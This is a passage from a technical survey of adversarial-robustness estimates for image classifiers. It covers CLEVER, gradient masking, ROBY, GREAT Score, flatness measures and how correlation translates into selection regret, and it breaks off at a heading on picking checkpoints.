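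Multiplying every logit by ten multiplies both g and L by ten and leaves the bound unchanged, so CLEVER doesn't have the logit margin's problem with scale. L is hard to find because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and nobody can check the slope at every nearby point. CLEVER estimates L in four steps.

1. Draw 1,024 random points within R of the image, compute the gradient of g at each, and keep the largest norm.
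2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. Extreme-value theory allows only three families of limiting distribution for the maxima of large samples, and this is the one with a finite upper limit.
4. Use the upper limit of the fitted distribution as L.

In the example, three of the maxima might be 5.7, 5.8 and 5.9. Using the largest would give 3/5.9, or 0.51, while the fit should extrapolate to the true limit of 6. On real networks, a goodness-of-fit test accepted the reverse Weibull distribution for nearly every image, but a good fit to the sampled slopes does not guarantee that the estimated limit is right. If the slope is steep only in a few directions that random points rarely reach, the sample contains no information about those steep slopes.

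Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, later refined the bound by taking into account how fast the slope changes. If b is the slope at the image and a is the largest curvature within R, no change smaller than

(−b + √(b² + 2a·g(x))) / a

can cause the switch. In the example, a and b are both 2, and the formula gives (−2 + √16)/2 = 1, exactly the true margin. The refinement did not help much on a real network. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with a random target class, the average score was 0.036, against 0.049 for the original version and 0.264 for the distance found by C&W.

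CLEVER also requires far more computation than AutoAttack. The settings above use 512,000 gradients for one image and one target class. CLEVER's appeal is that it does not depend on whether any particular attack succeeds.

### How closely CLEVER agrees with attacks

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* compares CLEVER with C&W on 11 networks. The table gives L2 distances for a randomly chosen target class, averaged over up to 500 images for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and up to 100 for ImageNet. Some researchers had proposed bounded ReLUs, which are units with a cap on their output, as a defence.

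| Dataset | Network | C&W distance | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One hidden layer | 1.833 | 1.432 |
| MNIST | Seven-layer | 2.005 | 1.227 |
| MNIST | Seven-layer, defensive distillation | 2.240 | 1.340 |
| MNIST | Seven-layer, bounded ReLU | 1.923 | 2.565 |
| CIFAR-10 | One hidden layer | 0.673 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-10 | Seven-layer | 0.372 | 0.146 |
| CIFAR-10 | Seven-layer, defensive distillation | 0.624 | 0.307 |
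| CIFAR-10 | Seven-layer, bounded ReLU | 0.303 | 0.103 |
| ImageNet | Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 |
| ImageNet | MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 |

The paper concludes that CLEVER aligns well with attacks, but how well their rankings agree varies by dataset. Kendall's tau between the two columns is 1 on CIFAR-10, −0.33 on MNIST and −1 on ImageNet. Each value is based on only three or four networks, and the ImageNet networks have similar C&W distances. When the target is the least likely class or the runner-up, the same ImageNet network ranks first under both CLEVER and C&W.

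A more serious problem is that some scores are too high to be lower bounds. A lower bound cannot exceed the distance to a known adversarial example, yet the MNIST network with bounded ReLU has an average score of 2.565 and an average C&W distance of 1.923. When the target is the runner-up class, the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer has an average score of 0.599 and a C&W distance of 0.262. CLEVER exceeded the C&W distance for 15% to 25% of images on Inception-v3, depending on the target, and for at most 4% on the other two ImageNet networks.

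*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applied CLEVER and several attacks to 18 ImageNet networks with accuracies between 41.5% and 82.7%. The attacks were run on 1,000 images, but CLEVER was computed on only 100 of them because it takes so much computation. More accurate networks were generally easier to fool, and the distances the attacks found grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the classification error. According to a summary of these results in *On the uncertainty principle of neural networks* (2022), CLEVER scores also fell as accuracy rose.

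So CLEVER and the attacks agree on a broad trend, which is weaker than agreeing on a ranking. A formula that measured only the error rate would show the same trend. Su and colleagues also found that networks from the same architecture family have similar robustness, so much of the variation lies between families. Choosing among similar candidates requires a score that can distinguish between networks within one family.

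The study also gives an example of the problem with logit scale. The C&W attack can be set to require that the target's logit exceed all others by a fixed amount. With that amount set to 40, the attack almost never succeeded against a small MobileNet, although this network was one of the most vulnerable when measured by distance. Su and colleagues attribute this to differences in the range of the networks' logits, and conclude that the success rate at such a setting does not measure robustness.

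### Gradient masking and CLEVER

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER fails for the same reason as many attacks. Suppose a network begins with a layer that rounds each pixel value up to the nearest multiple of 1/255. The rounding barely changes an image, so the network remains as vulnerable as before. But its output is now flat between steps, so the gradient is zero at almost every random point. The estimate of L becomes zero, and CLEVER reports its maximum score, R. In the example above, rounding x up to the nearest tenth would raise the score from 0.5 to 2, while the true margin would stay at about 1. The score can exceed the true margin because, as Goodfellow points out, CLEVER only estimates a bound.

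CLEVER's theory assumes finite slopes, but a staircase has jumps, so Goodfellow replaced them with steep ramps that satisfy the assumption. If the ramps are narrow enough, a finite random sample will almost certainly miss them. Ordinary computer arithmetic can have the same effect by rounding very small gradients to zero. In either case, the user gets a high score without any warning.

Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER avoids some kinds of masking by design. It uses logits, so saturation in the final softmax layer (which turns logits into probabilities) doesn't affect it, and it samples gradients at many points instead of only at the image. For layers such as the staircase, they proposed running the layer normally in the forward pass and treating it as if it returned its input unchanged when computing gradients. They tested this on a 121-layer DenseNet with 100 ImageNet images and two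 forms of preprocessing, neither of which raised the average score. For a random target class, that score was 0.356 for the plain network, 0.262 with colours reduced to 3 bits per channel, and 0.278 with JPEG compression.

This works when the evaluator knows which layer hides the gradients. Goodfellow had already allowed for that case, and his point that the score can fail without warning still stands. Such failures matter especially for selection, because picking the highest CLEVER score from many candidates would favour any network whose gradients happened to be uninformative, and that network may have no identifiable layer to bypass. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes measuring the degree of gradient masking directly, much as validation accuracy is used to detect overfitting. A reliable measure of this kind could warn evaluators when a score is untrustworthy.

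### Measuring how far the output can move

Yu, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness*, score a network by how much its output can change within a fixed budget. They plotted the gap between the correct logit and the highest other logit around individual images. The plots showed sharp peaks and steep slopes for ordinary networks and a wide, flat plateau for adversarially trained ones. Their score for an image is

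ψ(x) = 1 / [ max over ||δ|| ≤ ε of KL( P(x), P(x + δ) ) ],

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. A flat plateau gives a small divergence and a high score.

P is a rescaled version of the logits, computed by dividing them by the largest absolute logit, adding 1 to each and dividing the results by their sum. Logits of (4, 1, −2) become (0.53, 0.33, 0.13). If the worst change within the budget turns the logits into (2, 3, −1), the rescaled values become (0.38, 0.46, 0.15), the divergence is 0.047 and the score is about 21. Multiplying all the logits by 100 would give the same score. When Yu and colleagues multiplied or divided the final layer's weights and biases by 100 in an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the score stayed between 57.9 and 59.5, while a version without the rescaling ranged from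 0.012 to 1,678.

The method uses gradient ascent to search for the maximum, so it is an attack similar to PGD but with a different objective. If the search misses the worst change, the score is too high. The method reduces computation mainly by using fewer images, which is reasonable because scores from batches of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images differed by less than 5%.

Yu and colleagues compared the score with accuracy under 30-step PGD and a 30-step version of C&W. The table includes gradient regularisation, a training method that penalises large input gradients.

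| CIFAR-10 network | Training | ψ | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Accuracy under C&W (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | Ordinary | 58.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet18 | Ordinary | 67.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DenseNet | Ordinary | 59.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| ConvNet | Gradient regularisation | 86.5 | 16.0 | 14.8 |
| ResNet18 | Gradient regularisation | 77.8 | 18.7 | 17.5 |
| DenseNet | Gradient regularisation | 77.9 | 18.6 | 17.2 |
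| ConvNet | Adversarial | 182.6 | 39.6 | 38.7 |
| ResNet18 | Adversarial | 162.7 | 44.3 | 43.1 |
| DenseNet | Adversarial | 142.4 | 39.1 | 38.8 |

The score separates the three training methods correctly but does much worse at ranking networks trained by the same method. It ranks the three networks trained with gradient regularisation in exactly the wrong order. Among the adversarially trained networks, it puts the ConvNet first, although the ConvNet's accuracy under C&W is 4.4 points lower than the ResNet18's. The scores may also vary between runs. In a separate comparison in the same paper, the adversarially trained ResNet18 scores 193.0, which would put it first.

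The score exposed gradient masking better than PGD did. A CIFAR-10 network with defensive distillation kept 72.3% accuracy under PGD and 0% under C&W. Its score was 60.5, close to that of an undefended network. The rescaling replaces softmax and cross-entropy, so the saturation that stopped PGD does not stop the search for the largest divergence.

However, with this rescaling, adding the same constant to every logit changes the score without changing any of the network's answers or margins. Adding 100 to all the logits in the example brings the rescaled values close to one third, so the divergence almost vanishes and the score rises from about 21 to about 29,000. A network can add such a constant through the biases of its final layer, so training on this score could raise the score enormously without making the network any more robust.

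### Scores that need no gradients

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ROBY*, avoid gradients by looking at how a network arranges the images of each class in its feature space. For each class i, they average the features of its images to get a centre and then compute s_i, the average distance of the images from that centre. For two classes i and j whose centres are a distance d_ij apart, the score is

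ROBY_ij = s_i + s_j − d_ij,

averaged over all pairs of classes and normalised. A lower value means tighter, better separated classes, which the paper takes as a sign of robustness. If two classes have spreads of 1 and 1.5 and their centres are 4 apart, the unnormalised score is −1.5. (The paper's written formula uses one minus the normalised spread, which would reverse the effect of that term, but its algorithm uses the spread itself.)

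ROBY assumes that images far from other classes in feature space are also hard to push across a class boundary by changing their pixels. It doesn't test this assumption, because it uses only unchanged images. A network can separate these well even if a tiny change to a pixel moves their features a long way.

Chen and colleagues computed ROBY for ten architectures on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The Pearson coefficient between ROBY and the success rate of PGD was 0.89 to 0.97 for L∞ attacks and 0.97 to 0.98 for L2 attacks. In all six comparisons, ROBY ranked the networks in the same order as PGD's success rate, including three CIFAR-10 networks whose L∞ success rates were 54.97%, 55.04% and 55.08%. Those rates differ by at most 11 images in 10,000, and the differences could easily change with another test set, so agreement this close needs independent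 replication.

The attack also seems to have been weak. It succeeded on only 39% of images against an undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet101, whereas PGD usually fools such a network on nearly every image. The paper gives the CIFAR-10 budget as 1.0 and the step size as 2 but doesn't state the units.

A better test is whether ROBY distinguishes adversarially trained networks from ordinary ones. Adversarial training lowered the score in 29 of 30 cases, but often by very little. On CIFAR-10, the score fell from 0.2088 to 0.2061 for ResNet101 and from 0.4138 to 0.4133 for ResNet50. The undefended ResNet101 scored better than nine of the ten adversarially trained networks. The paper does not report attack success rates for these networks, but if adversarial training had roughly its usual effect, ROBY would rank a fragile network above nearly all the robust ones.

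ROBY took 0.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 network and PGD took 31 seconds. ROBY is much faster, but the time saved is small when each candidate takes hours to train.

GREAT Score also uses only the network's outputs, and it replaces the test set with artificial images. Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, generate images of known classes with a model trained to imitate the dataset, convert the classifier's logits to values between 0 and 1, and compute for each image

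√(π/2) · max( f_c − max over k ≠ c of f_k, 0 ),

where f_c is the output for the correct class and f_k the output for class k. The score is the average over, for example, 500 images. An image with outputs of 0.8 for the correct class and 0.3 for the next contributes 1.253 × 0.5, or 0.63. A misclassified image contributes zero.

The paper presents this average as a certified lower bound on the average L2 margin of the generated images. The bound fails for some classifiers that its theorem covers. If a classifier's outputs are always exactly 0 or 1, each correctly classified image contributes 1.253 to the average, even when the nearest boundary is only 0.01 away. The proof takes its constant from a result about functions averaged over Gaussian noise, which are smooth, but the score uses the classifier's output on single images without that averaging.

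In practice this makes GREAT Score a measure of confidence. Wang and colleagues had found that confidence was at its maximum for most images on an undefended network. With softmax outputs, such a network would score close to the maximum of 1.253. Li and colleagues compared the score with AutoAttack only on RobustBench networks with robust accuracy above zero, so these comparisons do not show how the score ranks undefended networks.

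The GREAT Score paper compared 17 CIFAR-10 networks at an L2 budget of 0.5. It reports a Spearman's rho of 0.66 between GREAT Score and the RobustBench ranking, which uses AutoAttack, though its table of scores gives 0.62. The network with the highest GREAT Score has 76.25% robust accuracy and the most robust network has 82.32%, a selection regret of about 6 points. Rho between GREAT Score and AutoAttack results on the same generated images was only 0.37.

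A calibrated version raised these correlations to 0.90 and 0.69 and put the best network first. To calibrate it, Li and colleagues ran C&W on the generated images for every network, then tried 200,000 settings of the function that converts logits to outputs and kept the one whose scores agreed best with the C&W distances. This version therefore depends on attacks. They also fitted and tested it on the same 17 networks, so it is still unknown how well one setting would rank new networks.

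On five ImageNet networks, the rank correlation (rho) is 0.8. With so few networks, a random ordering does at least that well about one time in 15. GREAT Score's clearest advantage is speed. The uncalibrated version ran 800 to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack on the same images. It can also score a network available only through an online service, because it needs only the network's outputs. Li and colleagues scored six online services that classify faces by gender. They also ran Square Attack on one of these services, where it succeeded less often on the groups of faces with higher scores (old rather than young, and without glasses rather than with them). That check compares groups of images on one network, so it doesn't test how well the score ranks different networks.

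### Forecasting combinations of perturbations

One can test the network directly on ordinary perturbations such as blur or rotation, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With ten kinds of perturbation, each either present or absent, there are 55 tests that use one or two of them and 968 that use three or more. *TestifAI* (2026) describes a way to run only the tests that use one or two perturbations and predict the results of the rest.

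The method applies perturbations, singly and in pairs, to a set of inputs and records whether the network classifies each changed input correctly. It then trains a model on these results to estimate the network's accuracy under any combination of perturbations. Testing can stop early on a given combination, so some estimates rest on only part of the data. The trained model is a robustness predictor, but it predicts from the description of a test, while the predictors in the previous section use the features of an image.

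This could suit comparing finished networks because each candidate gets its own tests, and accuracy under a given combination means the same thing for every network. The forecasts depend on whether tests of single perturbations and pairs provide enough information about larger combinations. *TESTNAV* (2026), which searches for combinations that reduce accuracy while keeping the input recognisable, notes that testing perturbations one at a time misses interactions between them. *TestifAI*'s approach can learn interactions between two perturbations from its training data, but that data would not include an effect that appears only when three occur together. A forecast of average accuracy under chosen perturbations also gives little information about adversarial examples.

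## How well an estimate must rank networks before selection helps

The robust accuracy gained by choosing networks with an estimate depends on how well the estimate tracks robustness, how many candidates there are, and how much they differ. A correlation measures only the first of these, so it doesn't show how large the gain will be.

### What a correlation is worth

To calculate selection regret, let R₁ to R_n be the robust accuracies of the candidates and k the network that the estimate puts first. Then

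regret = max(R₁, …, R_n) − R_k.

If the best candidate has 54% robust accuracy and the first choice has 52%, the regret is 2 points. The gain from selection is R_k minus the average robust accuracy of all candidates, which is the expected result of a random choice.

A simple model connects both quantities to the correlation. Suppose that the estimate and robust accuracy follow a joint normal distribution with Pearson coefficient r, and that robust accuracy has a standard deviation of σ points across the candidates. A network whose score lies z standard deviations above the mean then has an expected robust accuracy r·σ·z above the mean. The highest of n scores lies on average m_n standard deviations above the mean, where m_n is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal draws. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Therefore

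expected gain = r·σ·m_n, and expected regret = (1 − r)·σ·m_n.

A perfect estimate would gain σ·m_n, so r is the fraction of the possible gain that selection achieves. Under the same assumptions, r = sin(π·τ/2), where τ is Kendall's tau, so a tau of 0.42 gives an r of about 0.61. With 1,000 candidates and a σ of 2 points, the expected gain is 0.61 × 2 × 3.24, or about 4.0 points, compared with 6.5 for a perfect estimate. The table gives the expected gain in points for other cases, also with a σ of 2.

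| Kendall's tau | r | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.42 | 0.61 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 0.60 | 0.81 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

Selecting from 1,000 candidates with a mediocre estimate gains more than selecting from ten with a perfect measurement (4.0 points against 3.1). This is the best argument for estimates that take little compute, and it is strongest for zero-cost proxies, which don't require training the 1,000 candidates first.

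### Close candidates and lucky winners

The same estimate has a lower correlation with robustness when the candidates are similar. Suppose the estimate equals the true robust accuracy plus an independent error with standard deviation e. Then

r = σ / √(σ² + e²).

An r of 0.61 at a σ of 2 points implies an e of about 2.6 points. If e stays the same but σ is only 0.5 points, r drops to 0.19 and the expected gain from 1,000 candidates drops from 4.0 points to 0.3. The gain falls proportionally more than σ because r, the other factor in the formula, falls too. A correlation measured on a varied collection of networks is therefore a poor guide to how well the estimate can select among near-identical ones.

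The winner's score also overstates its quality. With a σ of 2 and an e of 2.6, the scores have a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, and the highest of 1,000 lies about 10.6 points above the mean. The network with that score is on average only 4.0 points better than the mean. The other 6.6 points are error, because a network is more likely to come first if its error is large and positive. In this model, the real share of the winner's apparent lead is r², or 38% here.

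The remedy is to measure robustness again with a strong attack that was not used for the ranking. Doing this for several leading candidates also removes much of the regret. In the example, attacking the ten highest-scoring networks and keeping the most robust one would raise the expected gain from 4.0 points to about 5.8.

All of this assumes that the estimate is as accurate at the top of the ranking as elsewhere, which may not hold under gradient masking. One masked network among 1,000 appears in only 999 of the 499,500 pairs, so ranking it first when it belongs last lowers Kendall's tau by 0.004. But anyone who then picks the top-ranked network loses all the robust accuracy that the best network would have provided.

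### Correlations across 1,344 networks

Real candidates differ in many ways at once, and Kim, Park and colleagues, in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, tested how much this matters. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 and varied eight settings:

- the architecture (ResNet18 or one of two Wide ResNets)
- the training method (ordinary, PGD adversarial training, TRADES or MART)
- the number of attack steps in training (1 or 10)
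- the optimiser (ordinary gradient descent, or AWP, which also trains against harmful changes to the weights)
- the batch size
- data augmentation
- extra training data
- early stopping

They then computed five kinds of measure on the training images. Margin measures describe how clearly the network separates the correct class from the others, and smoothness measures describe how far the output moves when the input changes. Flatness measures describe how much the loss rises when the weights change, and gradient norms describe how steeply the loss changes with the input or the weights. The fifth kind was norms of the weights.

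The main target was the robust generalization gap, the difference between robust accuracy on training data and on test data, both measured under ten-step PGD at 8/255. The gap ranged from 0 to 70 points. Some networks resisted the attack on every training image, but none exceeded 65% robust accuracy on the test set.

To see whether a measure works when only one setting changes, Kim and colleagues formed groups of networks that were identical except for that setting. They computed Kendall's tau within each group and averaged the results. The table shows this average and its standard deviation for two of the eight settings. The last two columns give tau over all the networks, one for the gap and one for robust accuracy on the test set.

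| Measure | Gap, only training method varies | Gap, only optimiser varies | Gap, all networks | Test robust accuracy, all networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on attacked images (margin) | −0.85 ± 0.15 | −0.59 ± 0.69 | −0.78 | −0.58 |
| Boundary thickness (margin) | 0.05 ± 0.45 | −0.15 ± 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| KL divergence under attack (smoothness) | −0.36 ± 0.36 | −0.26 ± 0.70 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
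| Local Lipschitz estimate (smoothness) | −0.20 ± 0.41 | −0.13 ± 0.71 | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Worst-case sharpness (flatness) | 0.07 ± 0.41 | 0.15 ± 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.18 |
| Average-case sharpness (flatness) | −0.31 ± 0.41 | −0.21 ± 0.68 | −0.36 | −0.42 |
| Input gradient norm | −0.29 ± 0.36 | −0.31 ± 0.74 | −0.42 | −0.17 |
| Weight gradient norm | 0.23 ± 0.36 | 0.31 ± 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.37 |

No measure was reliable across all the settings. Cross-entropy on attacked images has the table's strongest correlation with the gap, but even that correlation has a standard deviation of 0.69 when only the optimiser varies. Small groups explain part of this spread. For example, the number of attack steps takes only two values, so tau within a group can only be 1 or −1. But someone choosing between two such networks has to make the same comparison.

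Pooling different groups can also hide or reverse a trend, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. One weight measure, based on the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights), ran from about 50 to 100 for ResNet18 and from about 140 to 200 for one of the Wide ResNets. Suppose three ResNets have norms of 60, 80 and 100 and gaps of 30, 40 and 50 points, while three Wide ResNets have norms of 140, 170 and 200 and gaps of 15, 20 and 25. Tau is 1 within each architecture but −0.2 over all six networks. The effect was weaker in the real data, where tau was 0.18 over all the networks and averaged 0.37 when the architecture was fixed. Boundary thickness had almost no overall correlation with the gap, but a strong one among networks trained with PGD adversarial training.

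Kim and colleagues identify the input gradient norm as the most consistent measure. Networks with larger gradients tended to have smaller gaps, even among networks with similar cross-entropy on attacked images, which complicates the case for penalising input gradients during training. The pattern also held on more than 100 published networks from RobustBench.

They used PGD because they estimated that AutoAttack would take at least a year on six GPUs. The two attacks gave closely matching gaps on all but two of 30 published CIFAR-10 networks. One of the two exceptions had been trained to enlarge its input margins, and Ngnawé and colleagues found that the same kind of training made logit margins unreliable.

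### A small gap can belong to a fragile network

The gap between robust accuracy on training data and on test data is the wrong target for choosing a network, because a less robust network can have a smaller gap. A network that fails on every attacked image has a gap of zero. Or suppose network A has 90% robust accuracy on training data and 55% on test data, while network B has 45% and 42%. A's gap is 35 points and B's is 3, but A's robust accuracy on test data is 13 points higher.

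The last two columns of the table show the same problem in real networks. Networks with lower cross-entropy on attacked training images tended to have larger gaps, but also higher robust accuracy on test images. Using this measure to find the network with the smallest gap would therefore tend to select a less robust one. The undefended networks probably contribute to this pattern, since they fail under attack on both training and test data. Choosing the network with the lowest cross-entropy would not be safe either, because the most robust networks had values between 0.5 and 1.0.

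Robust accuracy was also harder to predict than the gap. For the more robust networks, Kim and colleagues fitted linear regressions that combined cross-entropy on attacked images with one other measure. These explained 86% to 91% of the variance in the gap, but similar regressions explained only 4% to 48% of the variance in test robust accuracy. One likely reason is that cross-entropy on attacked training images nearly determines the training accuracy, which is one of the two terms in the gap.

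### Do flat minima mean robust networks?

Kim and colleagues conclude that flatness measures correlate poorly with robust generalization, and that sharper networks can even have smaller gaps. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) had reported nearly the opposite in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*. To compute their average-case measure, they add random changes to each layer's weights, up to half the layer's norm, attack the images again and record how much the loss on adversarial examples rises. Across their networks, the measure's correlation with the loss on adversarial test images was 0.85 (Pearson) and 0.87 (Spearman). A worst-case version, which searches for the most harmful weight change within a much smaller range, had a Pearson correlation of 0.54.

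The two studies mostly measured different things. Stutz and colleagues used the absolute loss on attacked test images as their main target, while the other study used a gap in accuracy. Stutz and colleagues' networks were all adversarially trained and mostly ResNet-18s, while the other study's 1,344 networks included undefended ones. When both studies compared average-case flatness with robustness on test data, they agreed on the direction. The table above gives a tau of −0.42 between average-case sharpness and robust accuracy, so flatter networks were more robust there too.

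They still disagree about the gap. Stutz and colleagues found smaller gaps in flatter networks, but they measured the gap in loss, which also depends on how confident the wrong answers are. They found that when the loss on adversarial examples is above about 2.3, the value for random guessing among ten classes, reducing it has little effect on the number of errors.

Stutz and colleagues also list the flatness and AutoAttack error of 19 training variants, which is enough to calculate the result of selecting the flattest one. Kendall's tau between average-case sharpness and robust error is 0.49. Given the spread in these networks' robust accuracy, the normal model predicts a gain of about 4.4 points. But the flattest network, trained with Entropy-SGD, has 41.4% robust accuracy, slightly below the average of 42.1%. The most robust network, trained with additional unlabelled images, has 51.1%,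 so the selection regret is 9.7 points.

The correlation comes entirely from the difference between two groups. The ten most robust networks are all flatter than the other nine, but tau is 0.07 among those ten and −0.28 among the nine. Flatness can therefore be used to rule out the nine least robust networks in this collection, but not to choose among the rest.

Worst-case flatness has almost the same tau, 0.52, but the network it ranks first has a regret of only 5.1 points. Estimates with similar correlations can therefore lead to quite different choices. The robust errors were measured on 1,000 test images, so sampling error could change the order of networks with similar errors, but it couldn't explain a regret of nearly 10 points.

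The same list contains a real pair like networks A and B. The Entropy-SGD network has a gap of 12.5 points, while a network trained with a cyclic learning rate has a larger gap of 18.2 points but is 5 points more robust on test images.

### Combining weight size and curvature

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, tried to improve on flatness by combining it with the size of the weights. Their index is

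WCI = sum over layers k of √( ||W_k||² · Tr(H_k) ),

where ||W_k|| is the Frobenius norm of the layer's weights and Tr(H_k) is the total curvature of the adversarial loss with respect to those weights. If doubling a layer's weights leaves the network's output unchanged, the squared norm quadruples and the curvature falls to a quarter, so the index stays the same.

The formula comes from an upper bound on the gap with random noise of variance σ_k² in each layer's weights. One term, ||W_k||²/(2λσ_k²), where λ is a constant, falls as the noise grows, while another, Tr(H_k)·σ_k², rises. At the noise level that minimises their sum, the sum equals √(2/λ) times the layer's contribution to the index. Because the derivation omits a third term, on the assumption that it moves with the others, and treats the loss as quadratic near the trained weights, a low index doesn't guarantee a small gap.

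Xu and Zhang tracked the index during adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. It broadly rose and fell with the robust generalization gap, though with large fluctuations. This is evidence about one network over time. The index and the gap could both rise as training continues even if the index could not rank separate networks.

They also used the index to control training on CIFAR-10. After the first 100 passes through the data, their algorithm adjusts the learning rate whenever the index exceeds a threshold. The final network had 52.98% robust accuracy, compared with 46.35% for a standard schedule. But at their best checkpoints, the standard schedule reached 53.04% and the new one 53.80%. Most of the gain therefore came from avoiding overfitting late in training, which can also be done by keeping the best checkpoint. None of the six schedules they compared it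 with makes the same learning-rate changes at fixed times, so the comparison doesn't show how much the index itself contributed. Computing the curvature also takes a lot of time, which weakens the case for the index as a quick estimate.

### Testing the choice itself

*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a fixed measure picks a good network before anybody sees the results on changed images. The changed images came from CIFAR-10-C, which contains corrupted versions of the test images, and CIFAR-10-P, which contains sequences of small perturbations. Neither involves adversarial attacks. The candidates were a three-layer convolutional network, a 32-layer ResNet and a Network in Network model, each trained many times with different optimisers, learning rates, batch sizes and other settings.

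A candidate set contained training runs with the same architecture, from the same sweep of settings, facing the same shifted test set. For each of 26 sets, a measure chose one run using only the original training and validation data. The target was a small gap between training accuracy and accuracy on the shifted images. Normalised regret is

(gap of the chosen run − smallest gap) / (largest gap − smallest gap).

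If the gaps in a set are 20, 22 and 30 points and the measure picks the run with 22, the normalised regret is 2/10, or 0.2. The last column of the table shows how often the chosen run was among the best 20% of the set.

| Selector | Mean normalised regret | 95% interval | Choice in best 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, variant scaled by weight size | 0.132 | 0.084–0.188 | 58% |
| Input gradient norm | 0.135 | 0.088–0.189 | 65% |
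| Sharpness | 0.144 | 0.097–0.196 | 62% |
| Validation accuracy, unchanged images | 0.178 | 0.111–0.255 | 58% |
| Cross-entropy on training images | 0.195 | 0.122–0.275 | 50% |
| Calibration error | 0.206 | 0.138–0.283 | 42% |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360–0.426 | 20% |
| Validation loss, unchanged images | 0.435 | 0.302–0.573 | 23% |

Calibration error is the mismatch between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Most of these selectors clearly beat a random choice. The best one removed about two thirds of the regret of a random choice, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.46 in the normal model. Validation accuracy, which developers usually compute anyway, removed 55% of it. Its interval overlaps widely with those of the three leading measures, so there is only weak evidence that they select better than validation accuracy does.

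The leading measures came first among many that Nakai and colleagues tried on the same 26 sets. These measures' scores are therefore subject to the same overestimate as a winning network's, and would probably be somewhat worse on new sets. The intervals also don't account for some sets sharing architectures or training runs. Normalised regret can't be read as percentage points, since 0.13 would be 2.6 points if the gaps in a set ranged over 20 points, but only 0.4 if they ranged over 3.

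Nakai and colleagues warn that a small gap doesn't always mean high accuracy on the shifted images. This probably matters little in this table, because they kept only runs with an average cross-entropy of at most 0.01 on the training images. Each misclassified image adds at least ln 2, or 0.69, to the total cross-entropy, so these runs misclassify at most about 1.4% of the training images. If the gap uses training accuracy measured in the same way, choosing the smallest gap is nearly the same as choosing the highest shifted accuracy. However, they did not choose this filter in advance, and some comparisons between families of measures changed when they removed it.

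They also checked how often a measure put two networks in the wrong order when only one setting differed. For Network in Network on CIFAR-10-C, many measures did no better than chance, or worse, when the learning rate varied, but they were more reliable when the strength of weight decay varied. So a measure that helps tune one setting may be useless for another.

Correlations found on unchanged images also did not reliably hold on shifted ones. Calibration and confidence measures had an average tau of 0.36 with the CIFAR-10-C gap for Network in Network, but only 0.04 for the three-layer network and 0.09 for the ResNet.

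### Looking at the shifted images before choosing

The correlations are much higher in Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*. Their score, effective invariance, compares a network's answers to an image and to a transformed copy, either rotated or without colour. If the two predicted classes differ, the image scores zero. If they agree, it scores

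√(p · p′),

where p and p′ are the network's confidence in the two answers. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 in the same class give 0.6.

Deng and colleagues computed the average effective invariance of 150 ImageNet networks on eight test sets, including sketches, artistic renditions and blurred images. On most of the sets, effective invariance to rotation had a Pearson correlation above 0.9 with logit-transformed accuracy. Including confidence in the score mattered on shifted images. A common alternative, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of class probabilities (lower is better), had a correlation of −0.86 with accuracy on the ordinary validation set. On three shifted sets, its correlation was between −0.30 and 0.13, while that of effective invariance stayed above 0.9.

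Effective invariance needs no labels, but it does need images from the shifted test set, whereas Nakai and colleagues restricted their selectors to the original data. Somebody preparing for an unknown shift therefore can't use effective invariance, because they don't yet have images from the new setting.

The 150 networks also range from old convolutional designs to large transformers with far more pretraining data, so their accuracies vary widely. If r is 0.92 across networks whose accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, the same estimation error would give an r of only 0.23 across networks with a standard deviation of 1 point. Deng and colleagues also tested 14 versions of one architecture, ResNet-50, trained with different kinds of augmentation. These followed the general trend on the ordinary validation images and the artistic renditions, but departed from it on a set of deliberately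 difficult photographs.

Deng and colleagues suggest using effective invariance to select networks without labels, but they report correlations rather than the regret from selecting networks this way. The score would also be easy to exploit if it were used as a training target, as DeepRobust-B's λ would be.

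## Choosing among checkpoints, hyperparameters and finished networks

Developers often have to choose when to stop a training run, which settings to train with and which finished network to use. They can compare the candidates without a formula, by measuring them directly or at least training them in a shortened form. The main question is how much measurement is enough to make the right choice.

### Picking a checkpoint

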